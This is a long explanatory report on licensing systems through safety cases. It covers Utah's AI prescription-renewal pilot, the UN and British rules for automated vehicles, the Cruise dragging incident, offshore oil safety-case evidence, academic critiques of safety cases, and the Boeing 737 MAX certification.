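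The chatbot is allowed to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled drugs. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the system checks the prescription against a national database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the answers are straightforward, it approves the renewal. Otherwise, it refers the patient to a doctor.

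Doctors were to supervise less as experience grew. For the first 250 patients, a doctor would approve each renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors would review every decision afterwards. From then on they would check a sample of 5–10% each month.

The contract lists what Doctronic must measure at each stage, such as how often doctors agree with the chatbot, but sets no required scores. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that the company must show "consistent safety" before it moves on, which leaves officials to decide what is good enough after seeing the results. A manufacturer with an FDA change plan has to commit to that standard beforehand.

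The numbers of patients are also small. By the 3/n rule, 250 patients without a serious error would give an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate, or 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. If all 1,250 patients had no serious errors, the bound would fall to 0.24%. Sampling afterwards would be slow to find a rare fault. If the chatbot handled 1,000 renewals a month and made one dangerous error in every 1,000, a 5–10% sample would include one about every 10 to 20 months.

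Doctronic's main evidence before the trial was its own scientists' study of 500 online urgent-care consultations. The chatbot's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But those patients had new complaints, and the study did not test whether the chatbot could tell when a long-standing prescription had become unsafe. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, says Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

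The state's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news, and in April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme. Alan Smith, the family doctor who heads the board, worried about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last appointment. Medical Economics (2026) had reported at the launch that the trial excluded higher-risk drugs, but the contract's list included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, but has since removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

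About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's own analyses, using a published scale, rated disagreements between doctors and the chatbot as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers had found ways to manipulate the system, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. According to later figures in ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with most of its recommendations.

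The American College of Physicians objected that agreement between doctors and the chatbot does not by itself show that the chatbot is safe to use alone. One reason is that the two judgements may not be independent. If the reviewing doctor sees only the history that the chatbot collected, and the chatbot failed to ask about an ulcer, both will approve the blood thinner. The signallers in Wales had the same problem when they checked speed limits on a screen fed by the faulty software. A patient's full medical record would give the doctor a separate source. In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the trial should require access to it.

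The contract is also weak on software changes. In its proposal, Doctronic promises "continuous improvement", including training on patients' outcomes, but sets no test that a new version must pass before release. The company could complete the first 250 reviews with one version and begin unsupervised renewals with another.

Utah nevertheless went further in October 2026, when it allowed Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients. Even if all 100 prescriptions were correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3%. The lower number of reviews is easier to defend here because the drugs are milder, the system excludes severe acne, and it can choose only from treatments that doctors have pre-approved.

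Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed FDA's permission. Doctronic considers its chatbot part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had approached FDA. FDA said in July that it had not authorised any AI chatbot.

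It is also unclear who would pay if a renewal harmed someone. Under Doctronic's contract, patients keep their existing legal remedies, and the company must cover claims against the state agencies. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for the AI. But the state agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the chatbot's renewals, if that doctor had no contact with the patient. Normally the doctor who signs is responsible. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts had not yet decided whether the company behind an AI system has the same responsibility.

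Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. The company must also show those terms to the state before launch. The contract does not make the company strictly liable, as a British nuclear operator is, so an injured patient may still have to prove that someone was at fault.

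## How are driverless vehicles licensed on safety cases?

Vehicle regulators have agreed common rules for driverless vehicles that centre on a safety case, whereas Utah set the terms for its AI prescribers one contract at a time. The United Nations forum that writes vehicle standards adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and a global technical regulation, because the countries involved belong to two different treaties.

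This regulation is the fullest attempt so far to license autonomous machines by safety case, but it has no track record because it cannot take effect before 2027. Most practical experience comes from American states, which let driverless cars onto public roads under simpler rules.

### What a manufacturer has to show

The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, and applies only to systems that do all the driving while they are switched on. The manufacturer must run a safety management system from development until the vehicles leave service. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an account of the draft by the law firm Sidley, says that internal and external auditors must examine this system periodically.

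The manufacturer must also write a safety case to show that the driving system is free from "unreasonable risk". As a general standard, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The safety case must define the operating conditions, which the car industry calls the operational design domain. These include the area, road types, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic.

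The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. In simulation, engineers can make a child run out from behind a van ten thousand times, with small variations, without endangering anyone. But if simulated tyres grip a wet road as well as a dry one, the car will pass tests that it would fail on a real road. The manufacturer therefore has to show that its simulator is credible and explain its limits. One way to show credibility is to repeat some simulated manoeuvres on a track and compare the results.

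Regulators can ask for demonstrations and further tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, suggests that assessors choose test scenarios in light of the safety case's claims, including some at or beyond the limits of the operating conditions. Under another proposal, after a collision during testing, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause and, if the driving system contributed, provide evidence before approval that it had fixed the problem.

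After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems to the authority. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on British policy, lists three kinds of report in the draft: initial notifications, short-term reports and periodic reports. Each vehicle also needs a recorder that stores data about what the driving system did.

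### Why there are few fixed tests

Vehicle regulations usually specify a test and a pass mark. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for systems that keep a car in its lane, gives the driver at least 10 seconds to take over when the system asks. The draft of the new regulation set no minimum, so the manufacturer has to choose a time and justify it in the safety case. Ten seconds may be plenty for someone glancing at a map on a clear motorway but too short for someone absorbed in a film.

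GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the UN forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. One reason is that vehicles vary widely, and a regulator would probably learn little about a slow shuttle or a motorway lorry from a test that suited both. Developers can also train a driving system to pass a known test without making it safer in other situations.

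The structure also has a diplomatic advantage, because the European and American systems can both use a safety case. European authorities approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements that either side would have to accept.

The drawback is that approval depends heavily on the regulator's judgement. For tests of how a system responds when it cannot continue driving, the European Commission proposed guidance that encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose. The proposal dropped earlier references to statistical methods for deciding how many people to test. A strict authority could reject a justification that a lenient one accepts. Under one of the two treaties, the other member countries must then recognise the lenient authority's approval,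 so a manufacturer may have a reason to look for a lenient authority.

A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), also identified requirements in the regulation with no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Japan raised a harder problem with some newer cars, which use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to choosing what to do. Engineers can see little of how such a model reaches a decision, and they may be unable to reproduce a mistake or find its cause. A safety case that divides driving into perception, prediction and control has much less evidence to draw on when one model does all three.

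### What is binding, and where

Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty. Member countries have six months to object, under the formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The treaty has 62 members, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so 13 objections would block it. That looks unlikely, since more than half of the members voted in June, all in favour. A country can also let the regulation pass but decline to apply it.

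The global technical regulation falls under a 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. It has no force in a country until that country makes its own rule.

| Place | Effect of the UN rules |
| --- | --- |
| Countries in the 1958 treaty that apply the regulation | They can approve vehicles under it from early 2027 and must recognise each other's approvals |
| Great Britain | The same, but a vehicle will also need a separate national authorisation to drive itself |
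| United States | None unless the federal government adopts its own rule |
| China | China is writing a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions |
| Canada | None until Canada completes its own rulemaking |

Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly" won't copy the text into its regulations. US law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a standard of "unreasonable risk". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, is instead updating its voluntary guidance and has listed the safety case as a possible chapter. It is taking comments until July 2027.

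### Software updates

Manufacturers send new software to vehicles over the air, sometimes every few weeks. An older UN regulation, No. 156, governs these updates. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says it assesses compliance by audit (*Cyber Security and Software Updating*). For each update, the manufacturer must record the purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it affects any approved feature, and whether the manufacturer asked for a new approval (Driving Vision News' *Managing Software Updates for Smart Lights* (2026)).

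This works well when an update changes something separate, such as the headlights. But retraining a driving model could alter how the car behaves at every junction, even if the engineers only wanted it to recognise roadworks. In May 2026 the drafters of Regulation No. 185 listed system updates and their thresholds among the subjects they would return to later.

Under a proposal the Netherlands made in October, regulators would audit how a manufacturer handles data, trains and tests models, and controls changes, so they would not need to approve each new model. The FDA's change plans for medical software also avoid repeated approval, but they require the manufacturer to set pass marks in advance for each kind of change. The Dutch proposal avoids test procedures for particular products, so the regulator would have to put more trust in the company's process.

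### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a national licence to UN approval. A vehicle must first get type approval, which covers its technical standards. The Vehicle Certification Agency then decides whether to authorise it to drive itself. To pass the "self-driving test", the vehicle must be capable of travelling "safely and legally" with nobody controlling it or watching the road and ready to intervene. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself.

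Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company or individual that takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. This entity is the duty holder and must keep the vehicle up to the legal standard throughout its life. It must be of good repute, competent, and able to pay for years of software updates as well as any penalties. Its finances matter because a car may stay on the road for 15 years, longer than many technology companies last.

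The Act treats two kinds of vehicle differently. The first has a "user-in-charge", a person who sits in the driving seat and may have to take over. The Act gives this person immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If the car exceeds a temporary speed limit while the user watches a film on the built-in screen, the user commits no offence, and the regulator can pursue the self-driving entity instead. The user must still be awake, sober and licensed.

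The immunity ends if the car properly asks the user to take over and the user fails to do so in time, though the car must still respond safely if this happens. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls or a car the user has left badly parked. It also doesn't protect someone who tampers with the car to make it drive itself outside its approved conditions.

The second kind of vehicle can travel with only passengers aboard, or with nobody. A licensed operator must oversee these journeys and respond to problems such as a breakdown. One company may be both the self-driving entity and the operator. *Safety Monitoring Framework*, a report by the transport research consultancy TRL, proposes that the operator set out its monitoring duties in its own safety case, based on a manual from the manufacturer. NHS rules divide the work between software makers and hospitals in much the same way.

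Once vehicles are in use, a regulator can demand information, interview staff and, with a warrant, search premises. It can order a company to fix a problem, compensate other road users or pay a fine. It can also vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and can do so temporarily while it investigates. Separate inspectors will look for the causes of accidents without assigning blame.

The harshest penalties are for misleading the regulator. A company commits an offence if it gives false or misleading safety information, or withholds information the law requires. The offence is more serious if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of accident that then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers who consented to the offence can go to prison, as can the person the company nominated to answer for its safety information.

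Parts of this scheme still exist only in outline. In its call for evidence, the department asked when a software change should require a new authorisation, but it had not proposed an answer. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

### How good a driver?

The Act requires safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government's draft, published for consultation on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposed setting the standard at that minimum. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard. The government replied that nobody had defined one, and that a higher standard would be inconsistent with the UN rules and delay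 the benefits.

The draft has ten principles, most of them about behaviour. A vehicle should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably, respond to the emergency services and stay within its approved limits. It should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. A fleet that saved many car passengers but hit more cyclists would therefore conflict with the principles even if total deaths fell.

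The British government considered setting a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, but decided against it. British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results in the near future, and Kalra and Paddock's calculations showed the same problem for American roads. Collision rates also differ between types of road, and some police forces' data are unreliable. In any case, collision figures only become available after the decision to authorise a vehicle.

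Testing behaviour is a sensible substitute, since an examiner can watch a car approach a crossing before the car is authorised. But the government assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will have similar accident records. An automated car can make mistakes that no careful driver would, and an examiner who uses human driving as the model may not think to look for them. Ministers will have to assess the fleet's performance every year, which should eventually show whether the assumption holds.

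### Checking the argument in service

The UN rules require a safety case, and UL 4600 describes in much more detail what it should contain. UL, an American standards organisation, first published this voluntary standard in 2020, and Philip Koopman led the drafting. The standard is mostly a long list of subjects that the safety case must address, with common pitfalls, and it calls for an independent assessment. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no road test.

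UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement, with a threshold, that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds in use. An ordinary performance statistic, such as the number of trips completed, qualifies only if a safety claim depends on it.

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars will hit a vehicle in front no more than once in 10 million miles. The claim rests on two estimates. A car comes within 1.5 seconds of a collision at most once in 10,000 miles, and one in 1,000 of those close calls ends in a crash. The time is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing:

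time to collision = 15 metres / 10 metres per second = 1.5 seconds

The indicator is the rate of close calls, and its threshold is one per 10,000 miles. If the fleet drives 500,000 miles a month, the company should see no more than about 50 a month. If it records 80 one month, the excess of 30 is more than four times the typical random variation in a count of 50 (√50, or about 7), so it is very unlikely to be chance. The claim has failed, although nobody has crashed. At the claimed crash rate, the fleet would have only one such crash every 20 months, so a company that waited for crashes would learn of the problem much later.

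The company can then look for the cause, perhaps an update that made the cars follow other vehicles more closely, and limit the cars' speed until it fixes the problem. It should not raise the threshold to 100.

An indicator like this is useful only if close calls are connected with crashes. The European Commission presented some evidence of this to the UN drafting group in October 2026. Researchers tested several measures on an American dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Time to collision scored 0.832, which means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 83% of the time. Distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883, and random guessing would score 0.5. But the dataset records human drivers, and an automated car might brake so quickly that a gap which is dangerous for a person is safe for it. It might also crash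 in ways unrelated to gaps.

### What developers argue

Aurora, an American company that develops self-driving lorries, published the outline of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicle drives safely when everything works, it stays safe when something breaks, it copes with misuse and unavoidable events, the company corrects the safety problems it finds, and the company is trustworthy. The last two concern the organisation, and the teams behind Nimrod and Ajax would have found these the hardest to support.

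In 2025 Aurora announced that it had completed the safety case for its route between Dallas and Houston, and began driving there with nobody in the cab. Texas did not then require a permit, so Aurora itself decided whether its safety case was good enough. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which built the lorries, though Aurora maintained that its system didn't need one. In practice, the outside check came from a supplier with its own reputation to protect rather than from a regulator.

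Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company and runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published its approach in 2023. Waymo also aims to show an absence of unreasonable risk. It looks for hazards in the vehicle's hardware and design, in the way the vehicle drives, and in the running of the service, and it reviews the credibility of the argument separately from that of the evidence. Both companies have published the structure of their reasoning without most of the test results behind it, so an outsider can check that the argument covers the right subjects but can't tell whether its claims are true.

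Waymo's crash record is better evidence. The British consultation cites the company's peer-reviewed research, which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Waymo's own later count, covering 127 million miles up to September 2025, showed 91% fewer serious-injury crashes.

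These differences are large, and only a serious flaw in the comparison would explain them away. But at the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had between one and two fatal accidents in 127 million miles, so the record is weak evidence about deaths. The comparison is also with drivers in general. If careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average, an 85% reduction against the average would become 70% against them, which would still comfortably satisfy the British standard. Finally, the results come from one company in the cities where it operates, so they give a regulator almost no evidence about a new applicant.

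### California and the Cruise collision

In the United States, the states decide who may operate driverless vehicles (*National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026)). In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs a permit from the Public Utilities Commission.

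To get a deployment permit in California in 2023, a manufacturer described its testing and certified that it was satisfied its vehicles were safe. The state did not require a safety case. In April 2025, the DMV proposed rules that would require one, along with a minimum number of test miles at each stage. Police could not ticket a driverless car for breaking a traffic law because it had no driver, but since July 2026 a separate state law has let them give the manufacturer a notice.

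In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On the night of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing Market Street and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

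Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the car had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is usually safer after a minor collision, but here that safety measure caused further harm because the system did not recognise that a person was under the car. A human driver who had just hit someone would have known not to move. A test modelled on careful human driving could miss this kind of mistake. The UN drafters are still working on the general problem, and a British paper of September 2026 listed open questions about the state a vehicle should reach after a collision or fault and what it must report afterwards.

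Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not mention it when they met the DMV that day. They later said they had played the full video, but the DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had chosen to rely on it instead of describing the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its statements to journalists and its first written reports to NHTSA. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on 13 October.

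On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November.

Cruise was later fined a total of about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on the business. Cruise paid $112,500 to the state commission in 2024 and $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports. It also agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000 after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Cruise had other troubles by then, but losing its permits hurt it far more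 than the fines did.

The power to suspend worked quickly once the DMV had the facts. The weak point was the eleven days when the DMV depended on Cruise to describe its own accident. Britain's Act addresses this more directly by making it an offence to mislead the regulator and by letting the regulator demand records. But demanding records helps only if officials know there is something to ask for, which is why routine crash reports matter. Those reports were also the basis of both federal penalties against Cruise. In 2026 NHTSA asked to renew the reporting requirement for another three years, in a shorter form that it said would reduce the burden on companies.

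## Is there evidence that safety cases make systems safer?

Nimrod and Ladbroke Grove show how safety cases can fail, but not how often they do. Inquiries follow fatal accidents, so they don't record the times when an engineer writing a safety case notices a badly placed fuel pipe and moves it. To find out whether safety cases prevent accidents, researchers would have to compare systems that have them with similar systems that don't.

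### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The obvious comparison is between an industry's record before and after it adopted safety cases, but disasters are too rare for this to work. For a cost estimate in 2011, the European Commission assumed one major offshore accident every 35 years. If a reform achieves nothing, the probability of a disaster-free decade at that rate is

e^(−10/35) = 75%

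If the reform prevents 90% of disasters, the probability of a decade without a disaster is 97%. That is only about 1.3 times the probability if the reform has no effect. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all would take about 105 years without a disaster.

The timing of reforms also makes them look more effective than they are. Governments tend to act after a disaster, so the period before a reform usually includes one and the next decade probably won't, whatever the government does.

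Safety case rules also tend to arrive alongside other reforms. After Piper Alpha, the government required emergency valves on offshore pipelines in 1989, three years before the safety case regulations. Companies modified their platforms voluntarily, and new rules on fire and explosion followed in 1995. Any of these changes, as well as the safety cases, could have saved lives.

Researchers can get more data by counting smaller events that have the same causes as disasters. Most ordinary injuries have different causes, so an offshore platform where few people trip on the stairs can still explode. Gas leaks are a better measure because they can lead to explosions.

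### The offshore record

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) tried to estimate the effect from the safety cases themselves. Thirteen of them gave each worker's annual risk of death before and after planned safety improvements. HSE multiplied that risk by the number of people exposed, counting twice the number on board because crews alternate. For one platform from 1978, with 214 people on board, the result before the improvements was

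0.0022 × 428 = 0.94 expected deaths a year

and afterwards it was 0.22. Across all thirteen installations, expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70%.

These were predictions that the operators and their contractors calculated before the work was complete. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and their owners were modifying them partly for commercial reasons. HSE acknowledged that the regulations were probably not the only cause.

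The changes that HSE's assessors obtained are more convincing evidence. By March 1995 they had raised 13 issues that an operator had to resolve before acceptance, and 575 that might prevent it. One owner could not show that the risks on its drilling rig were tolerable, so it withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. Other companies replaced mooring lines or agreed to protect the routes to lifeboats from heat. Safety case reviews led directly to these improvements, though a good inspector might have demanded some of them under another system.

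HSE also commissioned surveys from Aberdeen University. Nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and most of the others gave more credit to Lord Cullen's report. Of 1,102 workers, 72% felt more confident that someone was managing the risks. But more than one in five thought HSE wrote the safety cases, so their confidence may have had little to do with the contents. By the end of 1995 the regulations had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion.

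HSE's count of oil and gas leaks begins in October 1992, a month before ministers made the regulations, so there is no earlier period to compare with. The figures below for the first two years come from HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases down in 2001/2*, and the later ones come from its *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022).

| Reported leaks | 1997/98 | 2001/02 | 2012 | 2021 |
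| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major | 13 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Significant | 139 | 109 | 39 | 15 |
| Minor | 66 | 128 | 58 | 53 |
| Diesel, helicopter fuel and similar, counted separately | – | – | 0 | 22 |
| Total | 218 | 241 | 105 | 91 |

The most serious leaks became much less common, though not steadily. HSE wanted major and significant leaks to fall from 113 in 2001/02 to 60 by 2007/08, but its *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* describes an increase.

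Output matters too, because an industry that produces less oil and gas has less to leak. The rate for all leaks was the same in 2012 and 2021, at 67 for every million barrels of oil equivalent produced per day, but the rate for major and significant leaks fell from about 30 to 12. The true fall may be smaller, since some of the 22 leaks counted separately in 2021 could also have been serious. The total is hard to compare over time because companies have had to report more kinds of leak since 2015, according to *Hydrocarbon Releases Statistics* by the industry body OEUK. Provisional figures in HSE's *Hydrocarbon Releases* (2026) show no major leaks in 2024 or 2025.

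Inspection results are less reassuring. In 2021 HSE rated 26% of the subjects it inspected as poor or worse, though this probably overstates the problem because HSE inspects weaker operators more often. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) reports that inspectors still find serious failings in how companies seal off equipment before working on it, the kind of mistake that began the Piper Alpha disaster.

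The British record is consistent with safety cases helping, but cannot show how much. Researchers had the same difficulty with a narrower 1996 reform, which required independent specialists to check the equipment most critical to safety. They planned to compare the reform with the certificates it replaced but, according to HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*, could not separate its effect from other influences or find enough cost data. They interviewed people in the industry instead.

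### Studies across industries

Other reviews have also relied mainly on what people say about safety cases. *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, published in 2012 by the Health Foundation, a British health charity, looked at six industries. It found that safety cases could encourage structured thinking about risk, bring evidence together and make assumptions explicit, but that they could also become a paper exercise or be written by the wrong people. The review is useful on how organisations use safety cases, but it did not measure whether those organisations had fewer accidents.

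From 2011 to 2016, the charity also funded a programme in which hospital teams wrote safety cases for clinical pathways, the steps in a patient's care. THIS Institute's *What can safety cases offer for patient safety?* describes this as the first documented attempt to do so. Hospitals are a promising place to study outcomes because patients are harmed often enough for researchers to count the incidents. But the programme was a voluntary improvement project, so it cannot show how a safety case works when a licence depends on it.

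David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill wrote two NASA-sponsored reviews of assurance cases, a term that covers safety cases as well as arguments about other properties. The first review (Rinehart et al., 2015) described twelve examples from different fields and reviewed ways of evaluating such arguments. Twelve examples can show how people use assurance cases, but not how often the method succeeds.

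In their second review, in 2017, they examined what it would mean for assurance cases to "work" and identified seven claims that supporters make, including that these cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods, allocate responsibility better and offer an efficient route to certification. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, point out that the review relied entirely on published literature and interviews, and the literature contained very little systematic evidence. Practitioners were often positive, but they may like a method because they know it well.

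Habli and his colleagues at the University of York work on safety cases themselves, which gives some credibility to their conclusion that the evidence is "weak". They add that nobody has shown most other safety activities to be effective either. They think it is more useful to ask whether a safety case regime is better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances.

### Leveson and confirmation bias

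Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks safety cases can make matters worse. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) argues that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. She wants engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

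An engineer who has to show that the hospital shuttle's doors are safe may test the interlock a thousand times and find that it always works. An equally honest and skilled engineer who instead asks how the shuttle could drag a passenger along the road is more likely to think of a coat caught in the closed doors.

Confirmation bias could also affect the regulator. A reviewer who reads a well-organised argument may follow its author's reasoning and check each step without asking what the author left out. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias. Writing the argument also takes time. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* warns of a "paperwork culture" much like the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave found in the armed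 forces.

Supporters of safety cases accept much of this criticism. Habli and colleagues call confirmation bias a credible risk, though they reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Tim Kelly had already warned about teams in which nobody could challenge the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby would require reviewers to search for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) and record them. Eliminative argumentation goes further towards Leveson's position, because engineers build the whole argument by trying to rule out such doubts. These are sensible responses to the bias, but no trial has yet shown that they overcome it.

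Wilkinson (2014), in a review of Leveson's paper, replies that British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases rigorously for this reason. He also objects to her statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". He writes that she gave no source for it and that North Sea data did not support it. The trend in the leak figures supports him, but the figures don't compare the North Sea with a similar industry that has no safety cases.

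Another reply is that prescriptive certification is also open to confirmation bias. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) asked why the bias would not affect the engineers who approve aircraft designs on behalf of the American regulator. A post in a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reported that some companies present the same evidence for the same equipment under both systems, and its author had seen no systematic difference in how they approached the work. This is one expert's impression, but Leveson's side has not measured the difference either.

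The two positions can be combined. A company can use Leveson's approach to find hazards and then explain in a safety case how it controls them. The danger is greatest when the same people write the argument, look for its faults and need the licence.

### Should regulators test the product instead?

Alan Wassyng, Tom Maibaum and Mark Lawford of McMaster University in Canada object for a different reason. Their paper *On Software Certification* starts with the example of a baby walker, which a laboratory certifies by running precisely defined tests with measurable results. The laboratory does not need to know how the manufacturer organised its design team, or to follow an argument written specially for that model.

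Regulators often examine how a company developed its software. *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases* (Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues, 2010) suggests that regulators do so "because we can". A good process helps a company write good software, but it doesn't show that a particular program is good. *Software Certification* (Wassyng, Maibaum and colleagues, 2011) asks whether there is a case against safety cases. The alternative is a standard for each type of product, similar to the codes that civil engineers follow, and Wassyng, Maibaum and colleagues think software certification should move closer to this approach.

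Such standards have the advantage that every manufacturer faces the same test and a regulator doesn't have to judge a new line of reasoning for each product. They can also preserve lessons from past accidents, which the author of a new safety case might overlook.

But somebody has to know what to test, and Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, notes that experts don't agree on the standards for software. Kelly recommends using standards and assurance cases together. Wilkinson makes a related point about American nuclear submarines, which Leveson had compared with oil platforms. Detailed rules suit the submarines better because one organisation runs a small number of similar submarines, whereas many companies run platforms that differ in design and equipment.

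Habli and colleagues describe a rule of thumb called the McDermid Square. The less familiar the problem and the solution are, the more argument, evidence and independent review a system needs. By this reasoning, Wassyng and colleagues are probably right about a new model of infusion pump whose hazards are well known, but nobody yet had the experience to write a complete set of tests for the first driverless taxi.

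### The Boeing 737 MAX

American civil aviation shows how well detailed rules can work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft mainly against published requirements. A manufacturer must analyse possible failures, but it doesn't have to present one overall argument that the aircraft is safe. From February 2009 to January 2025, no crash of a large American-operated passenger aircraft killed more than one person. Highly trained crews and decades of thorough accident investigation also contributed to this record.

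The same system approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault and correct it within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the faulty sensor, which would also have set off several other alarms. The test pilots therefore had an easier problem than the crews who died.

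Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development, raising the maximum movement of the horizontal tail per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In 2020 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change.

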